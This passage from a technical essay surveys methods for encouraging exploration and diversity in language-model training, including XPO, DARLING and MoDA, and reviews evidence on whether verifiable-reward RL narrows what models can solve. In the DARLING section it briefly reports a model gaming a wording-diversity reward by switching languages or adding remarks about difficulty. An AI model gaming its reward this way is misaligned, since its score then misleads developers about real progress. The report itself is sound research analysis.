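rounds of training. With $\beta$ at 0.01, this is about 134,000 rounds, but with $\beta$ at 0.05 it is only six. The result is therefore much more worrying at the lower end of the range that developers use. It is also a worst case, since it proves that such a reference model exists, but not that real ones are like it.

### A bonus for leaving familiar answers

Their remedy is Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), which adds one term to online DPO. Each round has three steps:

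1. The current model writes one answer to a prompt, and the frozen reference model writes another.
2. A judge picks the better answer, and the pair joins the collection from earlier rounds.
3. The model trains on the whole collection with DPO's usual loss, plus a bonus for giving less probability to the reference model's answers.

The training minimises

$$\alpha \sum_i \ln \pi(\tilde{y}_i) \;-\; \sum_{(y_+,\,y_-)} \ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_+)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_+)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_-)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_-)}\right)$$

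The first sum is the bonus, which runs over the answers $\tilde{y}_i$ from the reference model and gets smaller as the current model makes those answers less likely. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the bonus. The second sum is ordinary DPO, with $y_+$ for the preferred answer in a pair and $y_-$ for the rejected one.

The reason this encourages exploration comes from the formula for the optimal model, which rearranges to

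$$\beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} = r(y) - \beta \ln Z$$

Here $\beta \ln Z$ is the highest value the objective can reach. If the comparisons have already determined the reward of a familiar answer, its probability can fall only if $\beta \ln Z$ rises. Making familiar answers less likely therefore means assuming that better ones exist. The model earns more reward if it finds better answers, and the judges' next choices correct the assumption if there are none. Reinforcement learning researchers call this principle optimism in the face of uncertainty, and the UCB algorithm for choosing among slot machines also follows it.

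The bonus determines which answers become rarer but not what replaces them. Suppose familiar answers have 99% of the model's probability and the bonus reduces this to 50%. If every other answer becomes 50 times as likely, the one-in-a-million answer appears about once in 20,000 attempts. Judges would see it much more often, but they would still have to read many other unfamiliar answers, most of them probably bad.

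### What the guarantee assumes

Xie and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons XPO needs does not grow exponentially in $1/\beta$, though it can with passive exploration. The number grows roughly in proportion to $C/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted gap from the best objective value, so halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples it.

The quantity $C$, called coverability, reflects how many substantially different behaviours the possible models could have. With only two possible answers, $C$ is at most 2, no matter how rarely the reference model gives the better one. With a million possible answers, $C$ is a million if, for each answer, training could produce a model that always gives it. The bonus stops a low starting probability from making the search harder, but having many possibilities to check still does. The guarantee is most useful when the possible models behave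 alike in many respects, which can make $C$ much smaller.

The proof also assumes that preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, that the best model is among those training could produce, and that there is a limit on how far those models can depart from the reference model. Each round must find the exact minimum of the objective, which is doubtful for a large language model because the bonus makes the minimum hard to find. Xie and colleagues expect it to get harder to find as $\beta$ shrinks, which is also when the bonus is most needed.

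The researchers tested XPO on a version of Llama 3 8B that had been through SFT, training it for three rounds with another language model as the judge. XPO scored 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2% on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, compared with 27.3% and 24.9% for the same training without the bonus. These gains are smaller than the 3-to-4-point differences that they say can arise between repeated training runs. On GSM8K, the score rose from 73.5% to 76.0% with the bonus and fell to 72.9% without it.

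The better argument for XPO is its efficiency. A model trained with XPO did about as well overall as one whose training involved generating four times as many answers. But the main benchmarks did not test whether the XPO model could give good answers that the starting model would almost never give.

### Do exploration bonuses favour familiar answers?

Li, Oh and Li (2025) argue in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that some exploration bonuses may not encourage exploration at all. They analyse a design that trains the reward model both to fit the comparisons and to maximise the best achievable value of the RLHF objective. The design is intended to score untested answers optimistically.

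They prove that this bonus has no effect on the trained model under the usual KL penalty. Only the differences between scores matter, so a reward model can obtain the bonus by adding the same amount to every score, without changing the trained model. With some other measures of distance from the reference model, the bonus is counterproductive. Under the forward KL, for example, it is largest when the trained model matches the reference model exactly.

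Their remedy, the General Exploratory Bonus (GEB), adjusts the reward inside the bonus to cancel this pull towards the reference model. The simplest version of the bonus grows as the trained model gives less probability to answers sampled from the reference model. It pushes nine times as hard against an answer that the reference model gives 90% of the time as against one it gives 10% of the time. Li and colleagues apply the bonus only to answers that lost their comparison, to avoid making good answers rarer.

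The objection largely does not apply to XPO. Li and colleagues acknowledge that XPO's bonus, as implemented, is a special case of their own. Their criticism therefore applies more to the theory behind earlier bonuses than to the versions researchers ran.

In their chat experiments, a reward model judged the answers, and the gains were small. With Mistral, the best version of GEB won 81.0% of comparisons with the starting model, compared with 79.7% for XPO and 78.4% for training with no bonus. With Llama 3, the figures were 75.0%, 72.4% and 73.1%, so XPO did slightly worse than no bonus. Output diversity hardly changed, with the share of distinct four-word sequences in the answers rising from 0.842 to at most 0.845.

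The results in mathematics are more impressive. Li and colleagues removed every training problem that Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts, leaving about 12,000 harder ones, and then trained on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. Averaged over three tests, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts was 56.9% with plain DPO and 62 to 63% with GEB. More varied wording could not have produced that gain. But a program decided which solutions were correct, so nobody had to recognise a good new idea. The comparison is also only between two training methods, so it doesn't show whether the model trained with GEB could solve problems that the starting model couldn't.

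### Rewarding surprise

Another approach rewards a model for producing text that is hard to predict. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) uses a small network to predict how each new token will change a numerical representation of the text so far. The network's prediction error is used as a bonus, in addition to the usual reward and KL penalty. The bonus for a particular kind of text shrinks during training as the network learns to predict it. A token gets no bonus if it was already the model's most likely choice, which leaves only about 20% of tokens eligible.

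Sun and colleagues tested the curiosity bonus on summaries of Reddit posts, using a reward model trained on human comparisons. For Gemma-2B, the share of distinct word sequences fell from 0.40 after SFT to 0.21 after ordinary RLHF, but only to 0.28 with the bonus, which therefore prevented about 37% of the loss. The average similarity in meaning between summaries rose from 0.54 to 0.70 after ordinary RLHF and to 0.67 with the bonus, so the bonus prevented only about 18% of the increase. For the larger Gemma-7B, it prevented less than 8% of the change on either measure.

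So curiosity mostly made the wording more varied, and this effect was smaller in the larger model. It did little harm to quality. The reward model's scores stayed about the same or rose, except that Gemma-2B's score fell from 0.95 to 0.88 when every token could earn the bonus. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10, the models trained with curiosity scored 0.1 to 0.5 points higher. None of these measures shows whether the models found new correct answers.

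Surprise is also a poor measure of quality. An invented word or a false statement about the Reddit post can be as hard to predict as a perceptive summary. Only the reward model can distinguish them, and its training data may not include any comparisons involving that kind of mistake.

### Sampling further down the list

Slocum and colleagues leave surprise out of the reward and change the KL penalty instead. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, splits the penalty into its two parts, so that developers can encourage variety without also tying the model more closely to the reference model. If $\alpha$ is now the weight on variety and $\beta$ the weight on staying close to the reference model, the odds between two answers become

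$$\left(\text{odds under ordinary RLHF}\right)^{\beta/\alpha}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1 and $\alpha$ at 0.2, odds of 4,800 to 1 fall to about 69 to 1. An answer that ordinary preference training makes a million times less likely than the most likely answer becomes only a thousand times less likely. The order of the answers stays the same, so the method makes a model sample lower-ranked answers from its existing list more often, which can still help if one of them is right.

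Slocum and colleagues tested it with 128 attempts at each mathematics problem. On the hardest GSM8K problems, it beat standard DPO by 10% and DPO with a raised sampling temperature by 4%. It needed 84 attempts to match standard DPO's result with 128. On easy and medium problems, however, standard DPO did best. They used 200 problems from each dataset and divided them by difficulty, so the result for the hardest ones may depend on few problems.

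These gains are in correct answers, but someone still has to find the correct one among the 128. The variety also reduces coherence. In one of their sample stories, a doctor's sister is unconscious in the first sentence but has pleading eyes in the last.

GX-Chen and colleagues, who analysed the two forms of the KL penalty, go further by making all good answers equally likely. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), sets a quality threshold and takes the most familiar answer above it, $z$, as an anchor. Any other answer $y$ above the threshold then gets the reward

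$$r(z) + \beta \ln \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

MARA gives a larger bonus to answers that were rarer under the reference model, exactly enough to cancel that model's preference. In the earlier example of a model that favoured algebra over geometry by 15 to 1, MARA with $\beta$ at 0.1 would add about 0.27 to the reward for geometry, and the optimal model would use the two methods equally often. GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA improved both the quality and the variety of outputs from language models and from models that generate chemical structures.

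MARA depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. If the judge mistakenly scores a bad answer above the threshold, MARA makes that answer as likely as the best one, and the strangest mistakes get the largest increase in probability.

### Rewarding different meanings

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DARLING, a method that multiplies each answer's quality score by how different it is from the model's other answers to the same prompt. A classifier decides whether two answers mean essentially the same thing. Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them use the same pun on "bug". Each of the jokes with the shared pun differs from only two of the other three, so its quality score is multiplied by 2/3. If those two jokes score 0.9 and the others 0.7, their scores fall to 0.6, while the others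 keep their 0.7 because they differ from every other joke.

Multiplying the scores means that a worthless answer gets no reward for being different. A wrong but convincing answer can still get that reward, because the judge gives it a high score.

Li and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an already tuned model, on chat prompts, using a reward model to score its answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the average number of distinct answers per prompt from 5.3 to 2.1, while DARLING, which also rewards variety, gave 5.5. The score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 31.9% to 48.7% with ordinary training and to 55.2% with DARLING. DARLING also omits a step that rescales the rewards, and omitting that step from ordinary training raised its score to 52.6%. Rewarding variety therefore accounts for only about 2.6 points of DARLING's roughly 6.5-point advantage.

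One of their examples shows both the benefit and a drawback. A user asks for a single shop to try for a leather wallet, without the reasoning. Llama 3.3 70B names Amazon all four times. After training with DARLING, it suggests Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, so the answers differ in content. But each suggestion now comes with several lines of reasons, which the user had asked not to get, and claims about warranties that neither the classifier nor the reward model checks against a source.

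In mathematics, Li and colleagues replaced the reward model with an automatic check of the final answer. The table gives the percentage of competition problems that versions of Qwen3-4B solved. The last column covers HMMT, the hardest of the four competitions:

| Training | One attempt | 128 attempts | HMMT, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.3 | 50.2 | 27.1 |
| Correctness only | 23.4 | 53.4 | 26.7 |
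| Correctness and varied wording | 22.5 | 54.5 | 32.4 |
| Correctness and varied meaning (DARLING) | 26.9 | 61.0 | 39.2 |

On HMMT, training for correctness alone did not increase the share of problems solved within 128 attempts, but DARLING raised it by 12 points over the base model. This is the clearest sign in these studies that rewarding variety can lead to new correct answers, though the base model might catch up if given many more attempts.

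Rewarding varied wording worked less well, partly because it was easy to exploit. The model often earned the reward by switching to another language or adding remarks about the problem's difficulty. Judging whether two solutions differ in substance is harder, and in mathematics the classifier learned to do it from another language model's labels.

### Numbered roles

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses a method called MoDA to train one model to play several numbered roles, with instructions as simple as "You are role 3". Six roles answer each prompt, and each answer is rewarded for how much its meaning differs from the most similar of the other five. Unlike the other methods, MoDA lets users switch off this variety by leaving out the role number. The model then gives an ordinary single answer, which is better for questions that have only one.

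Only answers above a quality threshold earn the diversity reward. A reward model scores five answers from the starting model, and the threshold is the lowest score plus a fraction of the gap between the highest score and the average. If the scores are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and the fraction is one half, the threshold is 3. An answer can therefore earn the reward even if it scores below the starting model's average, although a separate quality reward still favours better answers. Penalties for excessive length, the wrong language and bad formatting block some superficial ways of making answers look diverse.

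When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the starting model, Qwen3-8B. Across four tests of creative writing and scientific ideas, a measure of how much the answers differed in meaning rose by 156%. Average accuracy on seven general tests also rose by 10.3 percentage points. Some of the variety may come from giving the model different role numbers, since changing the prompt can change the answer even without training.

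These differences are in content as well as wording. But shades of blue are unusually easy to judge, because a judge can see at once whether an answer is acceptable. A model could also produce six scientific hypotheses that differ widely in meaning and all get high scores from a reward model, but are all false. A researcher could use the distance between them to see that there are six ideas to test, but the quality score mostly reflects how promising the ideas look before anyone tests them.

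### When the judge is wrong

Exploration adds missing comparisons, but it doesn't correct labellers' mistakes. In the stale loaf example, an exploration bonus would make the model suggest the tap and the oven more often during training, but most labellers would still prefer the dry cloth. More samples would only reinforce the wrong preference in the reward model.

Reward models are least reliable on unfamiliar answers, so a method that seeks out such answers needs fresh judgements more than ordinary RLHF does. Some of these experiments got new judgements from other models or automatic checks, while others kept the reward model fixed after it had learned from earlier comparisons. None of the studies had people judge a language model's new answers round after round, which Xie and colleagues hope could take models beyond human ability.

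Exploration would be more useful if labellers could see results as well as text. Labellers who tried both methods on real loaves would soon prefer the oven, an answer the model had found by exploring. But where tests are slow, an exploration bonus that produced ten times as many unusual proposals would also require ten times as much testing.

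## Do checkable rewards produce more exploration than human approval?

Checkable rewards mostly don't produce more exploration than human approval, at least as developers usually apply them. Verifiable-reward training (RLVR) makes a model much more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but given hundreds of attempts, the starting model often solves as many problems as the trained one, or more. No labeller judges the answers in RLVR, so a human preference for familiar wording or agreement can't cause this narrowing, and human approval can't fully explain why models narrow. Later studies have found conditions under which RLVR adds solutions, but standard training often loses more solutions than it gains.

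### One attempt or a hundred

Most of the evidence uses pass@k, the share of problems solved within $k$ attempts. Suppose a test has 100 problems. The starting model solves 80 of them, each about once in ten attempts, and never solves the other 20. After RLVR, it solves 60 of the problems nine times out of ten and never solves the other 40.

| Attempts per problem | Starting model | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
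| 1 | 8% | 54% |
| 10 | 52% | 60% |
| 14 | 62% | 60% |
| 100 | 80% | 60% |

The trained model is the better choice for someone who wants a single answer, but the starting model is better for someone who can easily check 100 answers, because it can solve 20 problems that the trained model can no longer solve.

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, it solves it at least once in $k$ attempts with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. Researchers don't know $p$, so they sample $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out how often a random selection of $k$ answers would include a correct one:

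$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If one of four answers is correct, three of the six possible pairs miss it, so pass@2 is 50%.

### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison for mathematics, programming and questions about images. In mathematics, they compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to versions that other researchers had trained by RLVR. These versions had no SFT or preference training before RLVR, so neither could have caused the differences. The training algorithm was GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each problem, then makes answers with rewards above the group's average more likely and those with rewards below it less likely.

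The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the largest base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. On AIME24, a competition with 30 problems, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. The pattern was the same for programming and image questions, although the starting models there had already been instruction-tuned.

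Lucky guesses could explain some of this. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 63% chance of getting the right one at least once in 1,000 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing correctly is nearly impossible in programming, where an answer has to pass a series of tests.

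Base models did not pull ahead in every experiment, though. Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with six different algorithms. At 256 attempts, three of the six versions were level with the base model or slightly ahead of it on new problems from the same collection, and all six were slightly ahead on MATH500, a different test. The clearer losses came with longer training, as their figures for GRPO show:

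| Training steps | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the improvement in the model's score with one attempt came in the first 150 training steps, during which its score with 256 attempts barely fell. Over the next 300 steps, its score on the new problems rose about 3 points with one attempt but fell more than 4 points with 256.

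These runs had no KL penalty. When the researchers added a weak one (0.001), the model did about as well with one attempt but much worse with 128. Kirk and colleagues were similarly surprised when they strengthened the penalty in RLHF. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its choices were as random as the base model's did not close the gap either.

Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that all the trained model's lines of reasoning were already present in the base model, but their evidence for this is much weaker. They generated 16 answers to each of two AIME24 problems with both models and measured each answer's perplexity under the base model, which is lower when the base model gives the answer's tokens higher probabilities. The trained model's answers had some of the lowest perplexities. But perplexity is an average over tokens, so it can hide a single unlikely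 step. In a 1,000-token solution, one token with a probability of one in a million raises perplexity by only about 1.4%, although the base model would almost never write that solution.

### Imitating a stronger model

Imitation did better than RLVR when models were allowed many attempts. Yue and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with SFT on worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. It did much better than its base model however many attempts they allowed, which suggests it had learned ways of reasoning that the base model lacked.

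Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, found something similar when they trained one base model with either SFT or DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on the same dataset. With one attempt per problem, the DAPO model solved 40.8% of the Minerva problems and the SFT model 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the SFT model solved 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the DAPO model 55.2%.

The comparison isn't quite even, because SFT shows the model complete solutions, so it can learn a method without discovering anything, whereas DAPO tells it only whether its own answers are right. The teacher, DeepSeek-R1, had been through large-scale reinforcement learning, so some of what the model imitated may have come from the teacher's own search.

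### Prolonged training

The best-known contrary result is *ProRL* (2025), in which Liu and colleagues argue that prolonged reinforcement learning can expand what a model can solve. In their view, base models catch up only in areas that their earlier training covered well. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. They used a KL penalty but periodically replaced the reference model with a newer copy, so that the penalty did not keep pulling the model back to its starting point.

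Wu and colleagues tested the resulting models and several others on 3,404 questions or fewer, with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each. Liu and three more of the *ProRL* authors took part in this second study, so the disagreement isn't between rival camps. An average can hide changes in which questions a model solves, so they compared the models question by question:

| Model after RLVR | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
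|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. Even two identical models would differ on some questions, because a rare correct answer may turn up in one set of samples and not in the other. But the gains and losses would be about equal. Chance could explain 16 gains against 23 losses, but not 48 against 175.

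The raw counts make ProRL look a little worse than they should, because its starting model had solved far more questions than it had missed. ProRL solved 48 of the 841 questions that the starting model had missed (5.7%) and failed 175 of the 2,563 that the starting model had solved (6.8%). The two rates are close, and some of the missed questions may be too hard for any model of this size.

Results also varied between tasks. On one kind of graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL solved 96% of the questions with one attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both solved 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts it solved 30% and the starting model solved 40%. The best support for Liu and colleagues' claim comes from three other tasks, including colouring graphs with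 20 points, where ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts.

On AIME24, the starting model solved 28 of the 30 problems with 8,192 attempts per problem, and version 1 of ProRL solved 25. I give this little weight because random guessing would find almost every answer in that many attempts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their tests check only the final answer, not the reasoning.

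They also found that a model can become less predictable word by word while its conclusions become more alike. ProRL's average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52, while the entropy of its final answers, measured over 32 attempts at each problem, fell from 1.30 to 0.66. Its accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%, so at least some of this convergence was on correct answers, which is desirable when a problem has only one answer. But the result means that high token entropy during training is poor evidence that a model is exploring different solutions.

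### Too much practice on solved problems

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, explain the losses by how training divides its effort between problems. Developers often sample only eight answers to each problem at a time. If one of the eight is correct, the estimated chance of success is 1/8, and the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is then

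$$1 - \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{256} \approx 1 - 10^{-15}$$

More training on that problem can make the model more reliable, but it can hardly improve pass@256. The training still makes the solutions the model already produces most often more likely and other solutions less likely, and this effect can spread to other problems.

The estimate of 1/8 may be far too high for some problems. If the true chance of success is one in 1,000, at least one of eight samples is still correct about 0.8% of the time, yet pass@256 is only about 23%. The argument therefore holds for most problems with an observed success, but not all.

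Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems, making 20 passes through the set. The share of training problems that the model solved on at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% to 64%. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, its average score on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% with one attempt per problem, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

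In the same study, the model began solving some problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row, mostly early in training, but it later stopped solving a larger number of others. A fall in total pass@256 therefore doesn't prove that the model learned nothing new. The base model may already have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems, though, since a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has about a 77% chance of failing it 256 times in a row.

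An intervention by Chen and colleagues gives stronger evidence. When they trained only on problems for which all eight sampled answers were wrong, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. GRPO provides no training signal on such problems, because every answer's reward equals the group's average. The researchers instead used a rule that makes each wrong answer less likely, which shifts probability to other answers, some of which may be correct.

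They developed this into a method called Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), which gives most weight to unsolved problems and leaves out those that the model solves often. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in 256 attempts:

| Test | Base model | Ordinary RLVR | BBG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| Minerva | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
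| AIME 2025 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

BBG kept most of ordinary RLVR's gains at one attempt and avoided RLVR's losses at 256. But at 256 attempts it only matched the base model on three of the tests. It was clearly ahead only on AIME 2025, where 10 points is three problems out of 30. Stopping after five passes through the training problems also avoided part of the loss from longer training.

Some of the improvement at one attempt comes from RLVR teaching the model to present its answers in the expected form, rather than from better reasoning. An automatic check usually looks for the answer in a particular place, such as inside a box. When Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any box, the base model's scores rose on every test.

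### Rewards of 0 and 1

A reward that only checks correctness does not by itself encourage a model to keep several solutions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) starts from the observation that a check returning only 0 or 1 gives the same average reward to a model that always repeats one correct answer and to a model that uses every correct answer. Without a KL penalty, both models score equally on the training objective.

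A KL penalty does create a preference. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the ideal model becomes the base model with its wrong answers removed and its correct answers in the same proportions. This agrees with GX-Chen and colleagues' result for algebra and geometry. But a neural network usually can't match the ideal exactly, and Dymetman argues that training then tends towards a narrower model.

He gives an example with five possible answers. The base model gives three correct answers 10%, 22% and 18% of the time and two wrong ones 25% of the time each, so the ideal proportions for the correct answers are 20%, 44% and 36%. Suppose training can reach only two imperfect models. One stays close to the ideal proportions but is wrong 7% of the time. The other gives a single correct answer 88% of the time and is wrong 2% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the varied model scores higher on the objective.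 With $\beta$ below about 0.064, the repetitive one scores higher, because its extra 5 points of accuracy outweigh the penalty for moving further from the base model.

This mechanism doesn't require a biased judge, and it would work just as well if a person marked answers as acceptable or unacceptable. The evidence is a proof about the ideal model and a small simulated experiment, so it remains uncertain how much of the narrowing in large models the mechanism explains.

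In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) instead blame the usual reverse form of the KL divergence. GX-Chen and colleagues' results make this doubtful as a general explanation, because the forward form can also have a narrow optimum. The remedy may still be useful. For each group of sampled answers, training reduces the difference between the model's relative preference for each answer and the share that the answer's reward would justify.

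Li and colleagues tested the method on optimisation problems such as routing, where many answers are valid but few are close to the best. It scored 43.9% on solution quality, compared with 40.1% for GRPO, so the additional variety also led to better solutions. But the method can only shift probability between answers that the model has already sampled.

### Bonuses for new answers

Narrowing can also reduce exploration during training. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) counted how many problems a model solved at least once during GRPO training, and compared this with how many the starting model solved when sampled the same number of times. GRPO solved problems faster at first but eventually had solved fewer in total.

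After training with GRPO, the model tried fewer different answers to problems it had never solved than the starting model did. This is surprising because GRPO makes no direct adjustment on those problems, so if problems did not affect one another, the model would treat them as it had before training. Song and colleagues conclude that learning to concentrate on one answer to solved problems also makes a model less varied on unsolved ones, where it most needs to try something else.

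Their remedy is a bonus that depends only on the final answer. A mathematics problem has a vast number of possible written solutions, but the starting models gave fewer than 50 different final answers per problem on average, so counting how often each one appears is practical. If the model has given an answer $N$ times, the bonus is $1/\sqrt{N}$, much like the bonus for rarely tried slot machines in the UCB algorithm.

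This bonus helped models solve more training problems but did not reliably help on new ones. The researchers suspect that it rewarded models for returning to answers already found to be wrong. Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a bonus the first three times, nothing the fourth time and a penalty after that. Another version reduces an answer's reward if others in the same group are identical to it.

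The researchers tested both methods on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Qwen2.5-7B base model, repeating each experiment three times. Both methods generally beat GRPO on new problems at every number of attempts from 1 to 32. The penalty for repetition also raised the number of different answers in a group of eight from 4.8 to 5.4 on unsolved problems, while the number on solved problems stayed at about 2.3.

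When Llama was trained on 996 problems that it had failed 512 times in a row, it solved more of them with the exploration methods than with GRPO. But none of the methods meaningfully improved its performance on new problems. An exploration bonus can help a model find the right answer by chance without teaching it an approach that works on other problems.

### When RLVR adds solutions

On the whole, the later evidence supports Yue and colleagues about standard RLVR on mathematics and programming, where reliability rises and the range of solvable problems tends to shrink. It doesn't support the stronger claim that RLVR can't take a model beyond its starting point. The gains are most convincing in a few circumstances:

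- The starting model rarely succeeds at the task, as with some of ProRL's puzzles.
- Training stops early or concentrates on unsolved problems.
- The reward also favours variety, as with DARLING's gains on the HMMT competition.

Another 2026 paper, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argues for a curriculum, a deliberate selection or ordering of training problems.

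Some Olmo 3 models kept 93% of their diversity after RLVR alone, but this is weaker evidence that RLVR can avoid narrowing, because most of those models had hardly improved. Training on payoffs also taught Gemma 2 to try more buttons in slot-machine games. In these games, the result of one try can improve the next, which isn't the case in a mathematics problem under ordinary RLVR.

### Approval compared with a check

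These results are evidence against human approval being the main cause of narrowing. If human standards were the main limit, replacing labellers with checkable rewards should have removed most of it. Instead, RLVR often makes existing solutions more frequent and produces few new ones, as the transmission argument predicts for human feedback. The more likely causes are that, under both methods, the model learns only from answers it samples and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

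Human judgement could still add to the problem. Automatic checks don't favour familiar wording, so typicality bias and sycophancy remain possible extra causes when people, or models trained on their preferences, do the judging. None of these studies trained the same model on the same problems once with human approval and once with an automatic check, so we can't tell from them how large any extra effect is.

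A check has a clear advantage over human approval when a good answer looks wrong. In the stale loaf example, a reward based on the state of the bread would favour using the tap and the oven whenever the model suggested it, whatever the labellers thought. But this would make little difference if the model hardly ever suggested it.

### New mathematics

Recent systems have gone well beyond these benchmarks. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute, reported on a test with 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, solved two of them in a run with a fixed budget. That is a low success rate, but nobody had solved either problem before, so the model can't have copied the solutions from human text.

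In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. Passing this check is strong evidence that a proof is valid, although people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. According to The Next Web, OpenAI says that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians have had very little time to examine the manuscripts, so they can't all be counted as established discoveries yet.

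These results show that a post-trained model can produce new mathematics, which rules out the simplest version of the claim that such models can only repeat what people have written. But any stage of training, or the computing power spent on each problem, could explain the results.

To credit RLVR with the proofs, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after that stage, on the same open problems and with the same number of attempts. If the earlier version also found the proofs, but only once in many thousands of attempts, RLVR would have made an existing ability usable. If it never came close, the case that the model discovered something new during training would be much stronger. Testing the role of human feedback would require a similar comparison before and after the preference stage. Without those versions or a detailed account of the training, outsiders can't tell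 which stage made the proofs possible.
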